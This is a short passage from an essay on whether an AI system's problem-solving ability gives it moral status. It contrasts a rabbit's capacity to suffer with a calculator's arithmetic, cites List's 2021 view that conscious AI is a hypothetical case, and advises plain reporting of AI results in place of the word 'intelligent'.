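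The mistake about value could be just as serious. If a rabbit can suffer, we have a reason to treat it well that we don't have for a calculator, however much arithmetic the calculator can do. An AI system could also solve far more problems than the rabbit without giving us that reason. List thinks there might be a case for giving AI systems a stronger moral status if they ever became conscious, though in 2021 he considered this very hypothetical.

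The critic's point is a good reason to avoid the word "intelligent" when a plainer description will do, although it doesn't make the comparison false. If a report says "This system solved 40 of the 50 design problems, including all 30 that the firm solved", readers get the same result and are less likely to infer anything about power or worth.
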